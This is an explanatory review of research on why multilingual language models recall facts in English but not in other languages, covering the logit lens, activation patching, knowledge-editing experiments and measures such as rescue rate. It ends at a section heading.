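# Recovering facts a multilingual model knows in English when it is asked in another language

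## What is a fact that a model can recall in English but not in another language?

A multilingual language model is a neural network trained to predict text in many languages. How well it recalls a fact depends on the language of the question, and English is usually among its best languages. LLaMA2, a model from Meta whose training text was about 90% English, names Ottawa as the capital of Canada when asked in English but answers 多伦多 (Toronto) when asked in Chinese. Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Lost in Multilinguality* to illustrate what they call cross-lingual factual inconsistency.

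Such a model gives people worse answers in Chinese than in English, even though the right answer seems to be in the same weights. To recover it, researchers have copied or shifted the model's internal activations, translated the question or only the name in it, let the model reason for longer or answer many times, and trained it further. A higher score afterwards does not show whether the method retrieved a stored fact or supplied a new one.

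### Facts and questions

Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights alone, without documents or a search engine. The usual test is closed-book question answering, in which the prompt contains the question and nothing that gives the answer away. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham et al., 2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on questions about local facts in twelve languages. The model succeeded on 34.5% of them closed-book and 94.3% with the relevant Wikipedia passage in the prompt. An answer counted only if the model also got the question right in the language the fact came from. These results suggest that the model understood nearly all the questions, and that most of its closed-book failures happened because it lacked the fact or couldn't retrieve it.

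Many studies represent a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Canada, capital, Ottawa). The question gives the subject and the relation, and the model has to produce the object. To ask for the same fact in many languages, a researcher needs only one template per relation in each language, plus the translated names.

Some studies check only the first token of the answer (a token is a word or piece of a word that a model handles as one unit), which can mark a wrong answer correct. For example, Wang and colleagues found that BLOOM, an open multilingual model, places Vinson Massif in South America (南美洲) instead of Antarctica (南极洲). The two Chinese names start with the same token in BLOOM's vocabulary, so Wang and colleagues score the whole answer.

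An English-accessible fact is one that the model states correctly when asked in English, regardless of how it answers in other languages. An English-accessible failure occurs when the model states such a fact incorrectly in the language being tested. For example, LLaMA2 names Canada's capital correctly in English but not in Chinese. Both terms describe only the model's behaviour, and a correct answer in English can be luck. A model that guesses at random among four options, independently in each language, will be right in English and wrong in Swahili on about 19% of questions, even if it has learned none of the facts.

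### Layers, the residual stream and the logit lens

These models are transformers, which split their input into tokens and keep a vector (a long list of numbers) at each token position. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA2. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token's vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Part of each layer, called attention, moves information between token positions. This is how the word "Canada" can affect the vector at the last position, where the answer has to appear. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by a fixed unembedding matrix to get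 a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

The logit lens performs this final step early. It takes the vector from a middle layer and decodes it as if no further layers remained. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, write the decoded token as

$$\operatorname{argmax}_t \ \operatorname{softmax}(W_u h_l)$$

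where $h_l$ is the vector at layer $l$ (after the usual rescaling) and $W_u$ is the unembedding matrix. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, compare the method to a print statement in a computer program, since it displays an intermediate value and leaves the run as it was.

The lens often shows English words in the middle layers, whatever the language of the prompt. When Llama-3.1-70B continues a French sentence about a boat on a lake, Schut and colleagues find the nouns *eau*, *lac* and *soleil* in these layers as "water", "lake" and "sun", before the French words replace them near the end. Small grammatical words such as *du* do not appear in English first. Wang and colleagues also find that English dominates the middle-to-upper layers of LLaMA2 when the questions are in Chinese. Because of such findings, researchers often describe the middle layers as close to English.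 The mix of languages in the training text probably explains much of the effect, since it tends to be weaker in more multilingual models. Of the words that Gemma-2-27b generated in Mandarin, 71% passed through an English form, compared with 41% for Aya-23-35B, which was trained on 23 languages.

The logit lens gives only rough evidence, though. In BLOOM, whose training text was only 31% English, Wang and colleagues decode a mixture of English, French, Spanish, German and other languages in Latin script. But *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions on BLOOM, so this mixed result is less reliable than the English one from LLaMA2. With any model, the lens can only produce tokens. If a middle-layer vector decodes to "Ottawa", it is closer to the English word than to the Chinese one, but that doesn't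 necessarily mean the model is working through an English sentence.

### Why an answer in another language goes wrong

A model can answer wrongly in Swahili for three reasons. It may never have learned the fact. It may store the fact in its weights but fail to retrieve it from the Swahili question, for instance because the Swahili form of a name does not trigger the associations it learned for the English form. Or its middle layers may compute the right answer, but its last layers may fail to turn that answer into the right Swahili word.

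In *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe recall in three steps. The model maps the names in the question into a concept space shared across languages, retrieves the answer there, and maps it back into words. They study the first and third steps. They note that missing knowledge is a separate source of inconsistency, but they don't study it.

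When a model retrieves an answer and then loses it, the logit lens shows the correct English word rising to the top in the middle layers, and a wrong word in the target language overtaking it near the end, as Toronto does in the Canadian example. If no correct word reaches the top at any layer, the model did not retrieve the fact. Lu and colleagues find both patterns in Llama-3.2-3B. The lens cannot distinguish a fact that the model failed to retrieve from one that it never learned, because the right answer is missing from the middle layers in both cases. Asking the question in English helps, because if the model answers correctly, and not by luck, some form of the fact is in the weights.

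A model might store a fact in one record that it uses for every language, or in several records, each tied to the wording of one language. *Beneath the Surface of Consistency* (Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues, 2024) tests this with knowledge editing, which alters some of a model's weights so that it gives a chosen false answer to one question. The researchers planted a false answer in one language and then asked for the same fact in the others. If the model used one record for two languages, the false answer should appear in both. On average, across pairs of languages with different scripts, when BLOOM could state a fact in one language, it could state it in the other 36% of the time, but an edit carried over only 8.4% of the time. Editing methods are imperfect, and an edit may change how the model words an answer without changing the underlying association, so the true amount of sharing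 could well be higher. Still, the result suggests that a model can give the same right answer in two languages from largely separate records.

When a model recalls a fact in English but not in Swahili, its weights may tie the fact to its English names and phrasing and hold nothing comparable for Swahili. One could say that the fact is stored but out of reach, or that the model never learned it in Swahili. The choice is partly a matter of definition, and the stricter notion of hidden knowledge requires independent evidence that the weights encode a fact the model fails to state.

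### Rescue rate, net gain and share of the gap closed

Suppose a researcher asks a model about the same 100 facts in English and in Swahili. In this invented example, the model gets 70 right in English, 40 in Swahili, and 35 in both.

| | Right in Swahili | Wrong in Swahili | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right in English | 35 | 35 | 70 |
| Wrong in English | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

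The cross-lingual gap, the difference in accuracy between the two languages, is 30 points. The model has 35 English-accessible failures rather than 30 because it also gets five facts right in Swahili that it gets wrong in English.

Now an intervention fixes 14 of the 35 failures and breaks 5 Swahili answers that were right. Nothing else changes. Three measures describe the result:

- The rescue rate is the share of English-accessible failures that the intervention turns into correct answers: 14 / 35 = 40%.
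- The net gain is the change in accuracy once the damage is counted: 14 − 5 = 9 points, which takes Swahili from 40 to 49.
- The share of the gap closed is the net gain divided by the gap before the intervention: 9 / 30 = 30%.

These measures can differ widely. A flawless translation system could put every Swahili question into English, have the model answer in English, and translate the answer back. This would rescue all 35 failures but lose the five facts that the model could recall only in Swahili. Swahili accuracy would rise to 70, with a rescue rate of 100% and the whole gap closed. A method that rescued the same 35 and kept the five would reach 75 and close 117% of the gap. Fine-tuning that only taught the model nine of the 25 facts it got wrong in both languages would produce the same 9-point net gain as the first intervention, but its rescue rate would be zero.

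Accuracy in both languages before the intervention and in Swahili after it is enough to calculate the net gain and the share of the gap closed. Calculating the rescue rate requires the results for each question.

Some studies instead report cross-lingual consistency, the degree to which a model gives the same answer to the same question in different languages. Formulas vary between studies, and Liu and colleagues divide the number of facts the model gets right in both languages by the number it gets right in at least one. For the invented model before any intervention, that is 35 / 75, or 47%.

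### The early record of inconsistency

Systematic study of this problem began with Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*. A 2020 study had measured how many correct answers pairs of languages shared in mBERT, an early multilingual model. The highest overlap was 34%, between English and Dutch. Qi and colleagues wanted a measure that did not depend on accuracy, so that two languages would also count as consistent when the model made the same mistake in both.

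Their measure, RankC, works on questions that come with a list of candidate answers, about ten on average. The model ranks the candidates in each language by probability. For every depth *j*, RankC takes the share of candidates that the two top-*j* lists have in common, and then averages these shares with weights that fall off steeply:

$$w_j = \frac{e^{N-j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{N-k}}$$

where *N* is the number of candidates. With ten candidates, agreement on the first choice alone carries about 63% of the weight.

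Average consistency between languages was low in all the models Qi and colleagues compared, and lowest in BLOOM-3b, at 25%. It tended to be higher between languages that share a script. The largest BLOOM model in the study had five times as many parameters as the smallest, but its average consistency was only about two points higher. Accuracy improved slightly but steadily with size. The models in the main experiments had at most three billion parameters, and Qi and colleagues warned against generalising from such small models. Goldman and colleagues later found something similar at larger scale in the Qwen 2.5 series. The share of facts that carried over from one language to another rose quickly up to 14 billion parameters, but a further fivefold increase added only about seven points. The larger models did recall more facts overall.

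### Test sets for shared facts and for local facts

Qi and colleagues assembled BMLAMA, a set of questions translated into every language it covers, to compare languages. Wang and colleagues drew on it for KLAR, which has 2,619 facts in 17 languages across 20 relations, such as capital, continent and religion. Every KLAR question ends with "The answer is:" so that the object comes last. KLAR leaves out relations with several correct answers.

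Ifergan and colleagues built the CLIKE dataset for their editing experiments from about 35,000 facts in 13 languages, taken from the public database Wikidata. Each fact is a sentence for the model to complete ("Bach was born in the city of"), with three phrasings per relation. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) is a newer, multiple-choice dataset of 58,807 Wikidata facts, each in 12 languages with one right option and three wrong ones. Most of its facts are set aside for training.

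KLAR, CLIKE and PolyFact test facts that a model could have met in many languages, but their construction does little to show that it did. CLIKE, for example, keeps a fact if Wikidata has labels for it in at least eight of the 13 languages. A label is only a name, so it does not show that the training text in that language ever stated the fact.

ECLeKTic and MultiLoKo test local facts. Goldman and colleagues wrote the 384 ECLeKTic questions from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of 12 languages, then translated each question into the other 11. One of their examples is about Tobias Meister, who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German and has an article only in the German Wikipedia. They use the lack of an article in a language as a proxy for the fact being missing from the training text in that language, which only a model's developers can check directly. For *MultiLoKo*, Hupkes and Bogoychev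 (2025) commissioned native speakers to write 500 questions in each of 31 languages, based on popular Wikipedia pages about topics of local interest. They also had the non-English questions translated into English and the English ones into the other 30 languages.

*Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (Diskind, Trainin and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIKE to test recall of facts that were also available in the question's language, and ECLeKTic to test transfer of facts from another language.

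Models can recall local facts better in the local language than in English. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues, 2025) reports that several models place Rashed Al Shashai in Saudi Arabia when asked in Arabic, but fail when asked in English or Swahili. On the paper's questions about 13 countries, Llama-3-70B erred 2.4% of the time when asked in the language of the country concerned and 9.9% of the time when asked in another language.

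Hupkes and Bogoychev measure the same thing with the "mother tongue effect", which is accuracy on local questions asked in the local language minus accuracy on the same questions in English. It was 6 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 24 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Part of Claude's 24 points may come from the scoring, since answers had to match the reference word for word and chat models strayed from the required format most often in English. For the base version of Mixtral 8x22B, the effect was about −2 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

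Even on CLIKE, whose facts are more widely shared, no single language is enough to recall all the facts a model knows. Ifergan and colleagues found that four models of about 7 billion parameters could state, on average, 42.5% of the facts in at least one of the 13 languages, but only 27.6% in their best language and 11.8% in a typical one. The 42.5% is partly luck, because a model with 13 tries will sometimes guess right. A method that routes every question through English can at best bring the other languages up to the English score. Such a method has even fewer facts to recover on ECLeKTic, because only 39 of the 384 questions come from the English Wikipedia.

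## Where does recall fail when the question is not in English?

Suppose a model has to complete the sentence "The main religion in Thailand is" in Japanese. Lu and colleagues propose that it produces the Japanese word for Buddhism in four steps. Its early layers turn the Japanese words into concepts shared across languages. Attention carries the relation, "religion", to the last token position. The middle layers extract the answer there in an English-like form, and the late layers convert it into Japanese. Recall could fail at any of these steps, and the remedy depends on which one fails.

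### Evidence for the four steps

In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, Tezuka and Inoue (2025) gave LLaMA3-8B the same questions in English, Dutch, Italian, Japanese and Korean and plotted the model's vectors at the last token. In the early layers, the Japanese and Korean vectors were far from the English ones. They moved closer in the middle layers, without fully merging, and moved away again at the end. The Dutch and Italian vectors stayed close to the English ones throughout.

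Tezuka and Inoue then looked for the neurons that push vectors towards the shared region. These neurons are in the feed-forward part of each layer, which processes every token position separately. They switched off the 1,000 strongest, 0.2% of the total, and tested the model on questions it had been answering fairly well. Its average score for word overlap with the reference answer fell from 0.64 to 0.15 in Italian and from 0.64 to 0.23 in Dutch, but only from 0.66 to 0.51 in Japanese and from 0.64 to 0.58 in Korean. Switching off 1,000 random neurons in the same layers lowered the score by at most 0.04.

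The neurons clearly matter, but Japanese and Korean were not the most affected languages, as they should have been if the neurons mainly brought distant languages into the shared region. The neurons may well have other functions too.

For the second step, Lu and colleagues used the logit lens to check whether the relation word becomes the top-ranked token at the last position before the answer does. At layer 16 of Llama-3.2-3B, the relation word ranked first for 43.3% of English prompts and 32.7% of prompts in other languages. Blocking attention from the last position to the subject and relation hurt recall most in layers 10 to 20, whatever the language. The model therefore seems to use the same process across languages, but less often when the prompt is not in English. Adding five solved examples before the question made both the relation and the correct English answer appear more often,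 at rates closer to those for English prompts. Part of the problem may therefore be that the model does not recognise the task when the prompt contains no examples.

Wang and colleagues found similar stages in LLaMA2-7B by comparing vectors between languages. Vectors for unrelated facts began to diverge around layer 9, which suggests the model was processing the relation. Vectors for facts with the same relation but different answers diverged from layer 12, as it worked on the answer. From layer 28, even vectors for the same fact diverged, as the model switched to the language of the prompt.

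### How often the English answer appears

Lu and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, on 477 facts of ten kinds, such as currencies and musicians' instruments. They wrote each fact as an unfinished sentence in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. The model correctly completed 21.3% of the 2,385 non-English sentences.

For each prompt, they also used the logit lens to check whether the correct English answer ranked first at layer 21, the layer where it tends to rank highest.

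| | English answer on top at layer 21 | English answer not on top | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right final answer | 385 | 123 | 508 |
| Wrong final answer | 407 | 1,470 | 1,877 |
| Total | 792 | 1,593 | 2,385 |

In 407 cases, or 21.7% of the errors, the model seems to have recalled the answer in English but still answered wrongly. Lu and colleagues attribute these errors to the late conversion from English into the language of the question. They argue that the other 78.3% occur because non-English prompts do not sufficiently engage a recall mechanism that works for English prompts.

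The first diagnosis has decent support. When the researchers gave the model the English answer and told it to translate the word, it succeeded 56.1% of the time, so it can often translate the word but doesn't do so during recall. Chinese was the extreme case. On the half of the data that Lu and colleagues kept for testing, the English answer ranked first for 18% of the Chinese prompts, and the model converted none of those answers into Chinese. Still, a model that fails 44% of direct translation requests will also lose some answers because it cannot produce the word.

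The 78.3% is harder to interpret because it covers all errors, including those on facts that the model also gets wrong in English. English accuracy on the test half was only 61.3%. If that holds for the full set, about 920 of the 2,385 non-English prompts were about facts that are not English-accessible. The model probably got few of these right in other languages, so they could make up close to half of all the errors, mostly among the 1,470. These errors are not evidence that the model fails to use a route for a Japanese question that it uses for an English one.

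The wording of some prompts may have added to the errors. The Japanese and Korean versions of "Elephant is biologically classified as a" are already complete sentences, meaning roughly "Elephants are classified biologically", so a natural continuation is a full stop, not "mammal".

### What the logit lens misses

About a quarter of the correct non-English answers (123) had no English answer on top, which is a problem for the proposed sequence. Perhaps the model found them without going through English.

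On the test half, about 26% of the correct answers to English prompts did not rank first at layer 21 either, even though those answers were English words. This suggests a more mundane explanation, that a reading at layer 21 misses about a quarter of the answers the model goes on to give.

The count of 407 losses may also be too high, since some of them may have little to do with language. Even for English prompts, where there was nothing to translate, the final answer was wrong 19% of the time when the correct answer was on top at layer 21. The matching rule could account for other losses. Lu and colleagues counted a token as correct if it formed any part of the answer's spelling, or if the answer formed any part of the token's, so a short fragment could pass for an answer.

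The choice of layer matters even more. The correct English answer ranked first in 225 of the 1,877 errors at layer 20 and in 957 at layer 26, so the share of errors attributed to the late conversion could be anywhere from 12% to 51%. Layer 21 is a reasonable choice because the English answer ranks highest there when recall succeeds, but the answer may not peak at the same layer when recall fails.

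Lu and colleagues apply the lens only at the last token position, so at every layer they would miss an answer held elsewhere. They also doubt the lens's reliability in early layers, where the first step takes place. Many French and Spanish answers are spelled the same as in English ("piano", for example), and the lens cannot show which language such a token belongs to. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) reports the same difficulty with Japanese and Chinese, which share many characters, and treats the lens as suggestive rather than causal evidence.

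### Switching off the heads that recall facts in English

Lu and colleagues looked for causal evidence by intervening on the model's attention heads, which work independently of one another within each layer. To find the heads that matter for recall, they used activation patching, which replaces activations in one run of a model with those from another run to measure their effect. For each kind of fact, they picked the five heads that contributed most to correct English answers. They then ablated these heads, or removed their contribution, while the model processed prompts in the other languages.

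Performance dropped sharply on prompts that the model had been getting right. On prompts it had been getting wrong, almost nothing changed.

The drop is good evidence that recall in Japanese or French relies partly on the same heads as recall in English. When the model answered wrongly, the correct answer's score barely changed, which Lu and colleagues take to mean that the model failed to activate those heads. This doesn't quite follow, because a score that is already very low can't fall much further. The researchers also tracked the score of the wrong answer the model gave, and this barely changed either, so the heads were not producing the error. But the heads would be just as inactive if the model had never learned the fact. Repeating the test only on failed questions that the model answers correctly in English would rule that out, as would checking whether the heads are also inactive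 when the model gets an English prompt wrong.

Another result does support Lu and colleagues' reading. With five solved examples in the prompt, ablating the same heads hurt performance again, and adding a steering vector had a similar effect. These heads could therefore access at least some of the facts, but the original prompt had not been enough to engage them.

### Answers lost in the last layers

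Wang and colleagues place the main failure later. For facts that LLaMA2-7B gets right in English but wrong in another language, they averaged the rank of each answer at every layer. Like in the Canadian example, the correct answer climbed in the middle layers, as it does when recall succeeds, but a wrong one overtook it near the end. For a Spanish question about the capital of the Netherlands, "Amsterdam" led in the middle-to-upper layers, but the model answered *La Haya* (The Hague). For a Chinese question about the capital of West Germany, the model switched from Bonn to Berlin.

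Wang and colleagues disagree with Lu and colleagues partly because they studied different errors. Wang and colleagues left out facts that the model cannot state in English, which may be a large part of the 78.3%. LLaMA2 also did far better on their questions, with an average accuracy of 71.5% across 12 languages, and every question ended with "The answer is:", so the model was unlikely to mistake the task. With fewer early failures, late failures make up a larger share of the errors. The average rank of the English answer would also improve in the middle layers if the answer reached the top in only half of the errors and stayed far down in the rest. The curves do not show how many errors were of each kind.

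Other work also finds that models can fail late, when converting an answer into the target language. In an example from von Rad and colleagues, a model ranks "London" near the top in its later layers but fails to produce the Spanish *Londres*. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) attributes a large share of poor outputs to this step, based on word translation from three source languages into 36 target languages. Word translation doesn't require recalling facts, so these results show that conversion can fail, but not how often it causes wrong factual answers.

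Some of these errors may come from competition between two recalled answers rather than from failed translation. Berlin is not a plausible mistranslation of Bonn, nor Toronto of Ottawa. The wrong answers are prominent cities in the right country, so the late layers may be adding a separate association, tied to the language of the prompt, that outweighs the English answer. This would fit with Ifergan and colleagues' finding that a model often keeps largely separate records of a fact in different languages. If two answers are competing, better translation would help only by strengthening one of them.

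### Does the model settle the language before the answer?

In Lu and colleagues' sequence the model finds an answer and then puts it into the right language. Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, found a different order in XGLM and EuroLLM, two models trained on 30 and 35 languages. They took the last-token vector from an English prompt, inserted it at the same layer while the model was processing another prompt, and recorded the answer. These examples show how they read the results:

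| Vector from | Inserted into | Answer | What the vector contained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The capital of France is" | "The language spoken in Germany is" | Berlin | The relation, but not yet the answer |
| "France's capital is" | "El idioma oficial de Francia es" (the official language of France is) | París | The relation, but not yet the language |
| "France's capital is" | "La capital de Alemania es" (the capital of Germany is) | Berlin, spelled as in English | The relation and the language, but not yet the answer |

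Vectors from the middle layers carried only the relation. Information about the language appeared somewhat later, right before the model extracted the answer. In mT5, which reads the input with a separate encoder, both appeared at about the same time.

An English vector also worked on a Spanish subject, so these models seem to represent subjects and relations in much the same way across languages, but extraction appears to depend on the language. If the model has already selected Spanish as the output language when it extracts the answer, a recall failure can't come from mistranslating an English answer.

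Fierro and colleagues studied only facts that the models recalled correctly, so their results do not show what happens when recall fails. They also inserted only vectors from English prompts. *Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) shows why using only English prompts matters. In Gemma-3-4B, last-token vectors from layers 15 and 16 of a run translating into English could switch another run's output to English, even if the vectors came from an unrelated sentence. Vectors began to carry the content of their own sentence at layer 17, and the model settled on a particular language other than English only around layer 24. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B went through the same stages in the same order.

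When XGLM and EuroLLM select a language at an early stage, they could be defaulting to English. They might still switch to Spanish or Chinese after finding the answer, as Lu and colleagues propose. Qian and Scherrer studied translation and reading comprehension, where the prompt supplies the content, so the order of these steps in factual recall remains open.

Fierro and colleagues also found that feed-forward sublayers do much of the extraction in most languages, while attention does most of it in English. If Llama works the same way, Lu and colleagues' ablation of attention heads would miss some of the recall in other languages.

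### Facts that never crossed over from English

Recall can also fail because the model never connected the fact to that language in training. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this with OLMo-7B, an English-centred model with public training text and snapshots from many points in training. For 1,197 KLAR facts in 12 languages, they counted the documents that mention both the subject and the object. The logarithm of this count correlated at 0.93 with the probability of a correct answer.

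The model recalled some facts correctly even though they were rare in the language of the question. For each language, Liu and colleagues chose the frequency cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. The model gave correct answers for 209 facts below the cut-off in Arabic, 296 in Chinese and 384 in Catalan, compared with 7 in English. The researchers attribute most of the non-English cases to transfer from English, where the same facts tend to be common. In their account, the model learns a fact in Arabic either because it appears often in Arabic text or, less commonly, through transfer from English.

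The apparent transfer occurred mainly in relations with few possible answers, such as continent and religion. A model can often guess these answers from a name, so the count of 209 transferred facts in Arabic is probably too high. Closer alignment with English did not guarantee recall. As training went on, the vectors for rare facts that the model got wrong also moved closer to their English counterparts, but accuracy did not improve.

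In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can use facts it learned in English when it is asked in Persian. They continued training a small English model, with 572 million parameters, on Persian text. For one version, they deleted every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject of any of 500 test facts. The model then chose among five plausible answers for each fact. On facts it got right in English, its Persian accuracy was 59.7% with the full text and 39.9% after the deletion. Deleting a similar amount of unrelated text did not lower accuracy.

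An English model with no Persian training scored 27.5% on the same measure, so Persian training added about 32 points. About 12 of those points remained when the Persian training text had no sentences about the subject, which is a fair estimate of transfer from English. There was almost no transfer for subjects that appeared fewer than 1,000 times in the English text.

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, found even less transfer with invented facts, such as a company called Cultramive that sells silver-plated bicycles. They controlled how often each fact appeared in each language and fitted the equation

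$$\text{acc}_A = \alpha + \beta_A N_A + \beta_B N_B + \varepsilon$$

where $\text{acc}_A$ is accuracy on questions in language A, $N_A$ and $N_B$ count the appearances of the fact in the two languages, and $\varepsilon$ is the error term. The ratio $\beta_B / \beta_A$ gives the value of seeing a fact in language B when the question comes in language A. For an English-Arabic model with 360 million parameters, one appearance in the other language was worth 0.9% of an appearance in the language of the question. With 7 billion parameters the figure was 5.9%.

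They also trained a model on two copies of English that differed only in their token IDs. The model shared essentially nothing between the copies, so separate vocabularies are enough to prevent facts from transferring, even when grammar and meaning are identical.

Models in wide use are larger and train on far more text, so they may share more facts between languages. But when a fact has not transferred to the language of the question, recall fails at the first step, however well the later layers work. In Lu and colleagues' breakdown, such a failure would count among the 1,470, along with facts the model does not know in any language.

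## What happens when activations from the English run are copied into the failing run?

If a model gets a French question wrong because its middle-layer vectors lack something that the English ones contain, copying in the English vectors should correct the answer. Activation patching tests this directly, and it often does correct the answer. But the English vectors may already contain the answer, so interpreting the result depends heavily on the controls.

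### How activation patching works

Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly in English, with B, but wrongly in French, with D. A researcher first runs the English prompt and saves the vector at every layer and token position. The researcher then runs the French prompt, overwrites the vector at one layer and position with the English vector from the same layer, and lets the remaining layers continue from there. If the model now answers B, the patch has flipped the answer. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, write the overwriting step as

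$$h_i^{(j)}(T) \leftarrow h_{i'}^{(j)}(S)$$

where $S$ is the source prompt (here English), $T$ is the target prompt (French), $j$ is the layer, and $i'$ and $i$ are the token positions in the two prompts. The other positions keep their French vectors, so the later layers work with a mixture of the two runs. Repeating the test layer by layer shows at what depth an English vector is enough to correct the answer.

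Multiple-choice questions suit this method because both prompts can end in the same tokens, which gives the researcher matching positions to copy between, and can have the same correct letter, such as B. With an open question, a patched Chinese run might answer "Ottawa" in English, and it would be unclear whether to count that as correct.

Patching the last token in the last layer succeeds trivially, because the model computes the next token from that vector alone. The model would repeat its English answer even if the French prompt were about something else. Patches in the layers just before the last succeed for much the same reason. A patch is more informative when the English vector still has to pass through many layers, or when it is at an earlier position and attention has to carry its information to the last position.

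### Correcting wrong answers in Italian

In *Can you map it to English?*, Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2025) patched Llama 3.1 8B on three multiple-choice tests. Belebele has 900 reading-comprehension questions in each language, each with a passage and four options. XStoryCloze asks for the right ending to a short story, and XCOPA tests common sense about everyday events, both with two options per question.

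On Belebele, the model answered 80.3% of the questions correctly in English and 69.3% in Italian. It had 148 English-accessible failures in Italian. The number in the other six languages ranged from 109 in Portuguese to 257 in Hindi.

For each failure, the researchers patched one layer at a time, at either the last or the penultimate token. At the last token, few Italian answers flipped before layer 16. The share that flipped then rose steeply, reaching about 100% in the final layer because the model computes its output from that activation. At the penultimate token, the share jumped at layer 14 and fell sharply after about layer 25. By then the Italian run's answer was already determined at the last token, so patching the penultimate token had much less effect.

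Patching the penultimate token at layer 14 corrected 102 of the 148 Italian failures (68.9%). The net gain is unknown because the researchers patched only failures. The same patch could well cause errors on some of the 49 questions that the model got right in Italian but wrong in English.

### The control with an unrelated question

The English vector might carry only the answer letter, B. To check, Ravisankar and colleagues repeated each patch with a vector from an unrelated English question that had the same answer letter. If only the letter mattered, the unrelated question's vector would work just as well.

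At layer 14, 41.2% of the Italian failures (61 questions) flipped only when the patch came from the matching question. The other 41 flips also occurred when it came from the unrelated question, so they aren't evidence that the patch carried information about the passage. The researchers report the same pattern in the other Belebele languages, where patching a few middle layers from the matching question corrected many answers that patching from the unrelated one did not.

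They also compared how confident the model was after each kind of flip, using the entropy of its answer:

$$-\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of answer $t$. Entropy is low when most of the probability is on one answer. For French Belebele questions, flips caused by the matching question had consistently lower entropy than flips caused by the control. Ravisankar and colleagues suggest that shared meaning stabilises the decision, while the control mainly adds a bias towards one letter. This is plausible, since the unrelated vector may push towards B while the French passage pulls elsewhere. They also warn that interventions of this kind could inflate the model's confidence.

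The control results are for Belebele, so they don't show whether patching transfers the meaning or only the answer letter on the two-option tests. Patching can also succeed by accident more easily on those tests, because any disturbance that changes a wrong answer makes it right. In one Hindi story from XStoryCloze, a medical student fails a test by one point but keeps studying hard. The model chose the ending in which she gives up. Patching corrected the answer only at the last token in layer 30, near the end of the model, where the copied vector probably carried little more than the answer letter.

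Ravisankar and colleagues conclude that misalignment with English in the middle layers is the main cause of the errors. The Belebele results don't quite show this. A patch at layer 14 replaces the output of all the earlier layers, so it would also repair a mistake the Italian run made at layer 5, or while reading a word in the passage. The patch shows where an English vector is enough to correct the answer, which may be later than where the Italian run went wrong.

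Their other evidence for misalignment is weaker. Without changing any activations, they checked whether each question's vectors were closer to those of its English translation than to those of non-matching text. In 30 of 33 comparisons, questions the model got right in both languages were aligned more often than the failures, but only eight of the differences were statistically significant. The comparisons also overlap, because they apply three alignment measures to the same questions.

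The larger problem for factual recall is that every Belebele question comes with a passage containing the answer. The model doesn't need to recall any fact from its weights, and a failure in Italian may mean that it misread the passage. Copying activations is also no use as a remedy, because it requires an English run that already answers the question correctly, and that answer could be used directly.

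### When the English run supplies the answer

The control shows that the patch doesn't work just by copying the answer's letter, but the English vector could still contain the answer in another form. In one Belebele question, a passage describes how people fence, and the right option is "In a duel format". By layer 14, the English run may have picked out the idea of a duel. If so, the patched Italian run only has to match that idea to an option. A vector from an unrelated question would lack the idea, so patching it in would fail regardless of what the Italian run had worked out.

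Nonesung, Siwathammarat and colleagues (2026), in *Changing the Script Is Not Recovering the Answer*, studied this problem with models that read text in images. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.905 out of 1 on questions about English passages and 0.338 on the same questions in Thai. The Thai score rose to 0.851 when the model also received the passage as text, so much of the difficulty was probably in reading the image.

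They then patched the last token's activation at the last layer, where the vector determines the first token of the answer and the model writes the rest itself. They took the English vector from either the matching question or an unrelated one. The table shows the share of failed questions for which the patched output at least partly matched the reference answer.

| Model and language | Matches the English answer (matching question) | Matches the English answer (unrelated question) | Matches the Thai or Hindi answer (matching question) |
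| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, Thai | 43.0% | 4.4% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, Hindi | 44.7% | 1.6% | 3.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B, Thai | 23.3% | 4.8% | 5.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B, Hindi | 25.7% | 7.4% | 4.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B, Thai | 15.0% | 5.3% | 3.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B, Hindi | 13.2% | 6.4% | 5.6% |

Activations copied from an English run on an unrelated question produced the right English answer in at most 0.8% of cases, counting only exact matches, compared with 4.1% to 25.5% for the matching question. Both kinds of patch switched most of the output to Latin letters. Any English vector could therefore change the language, but the right answer depended on the English run having been given the right passage. Some outputs partly matched the answer to the unrelated question, which suggests that the vector carried that answer.

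Patching so late makes it especially likely that the answer comes from the English run, so these figures are weak evidence about a patch at layer 14. They do show how misleading a rescue rate can be, because without the unrelated question, the 43% for Thai would look like answers that the model had computed but could not output.

### A concept or a ready-made word?

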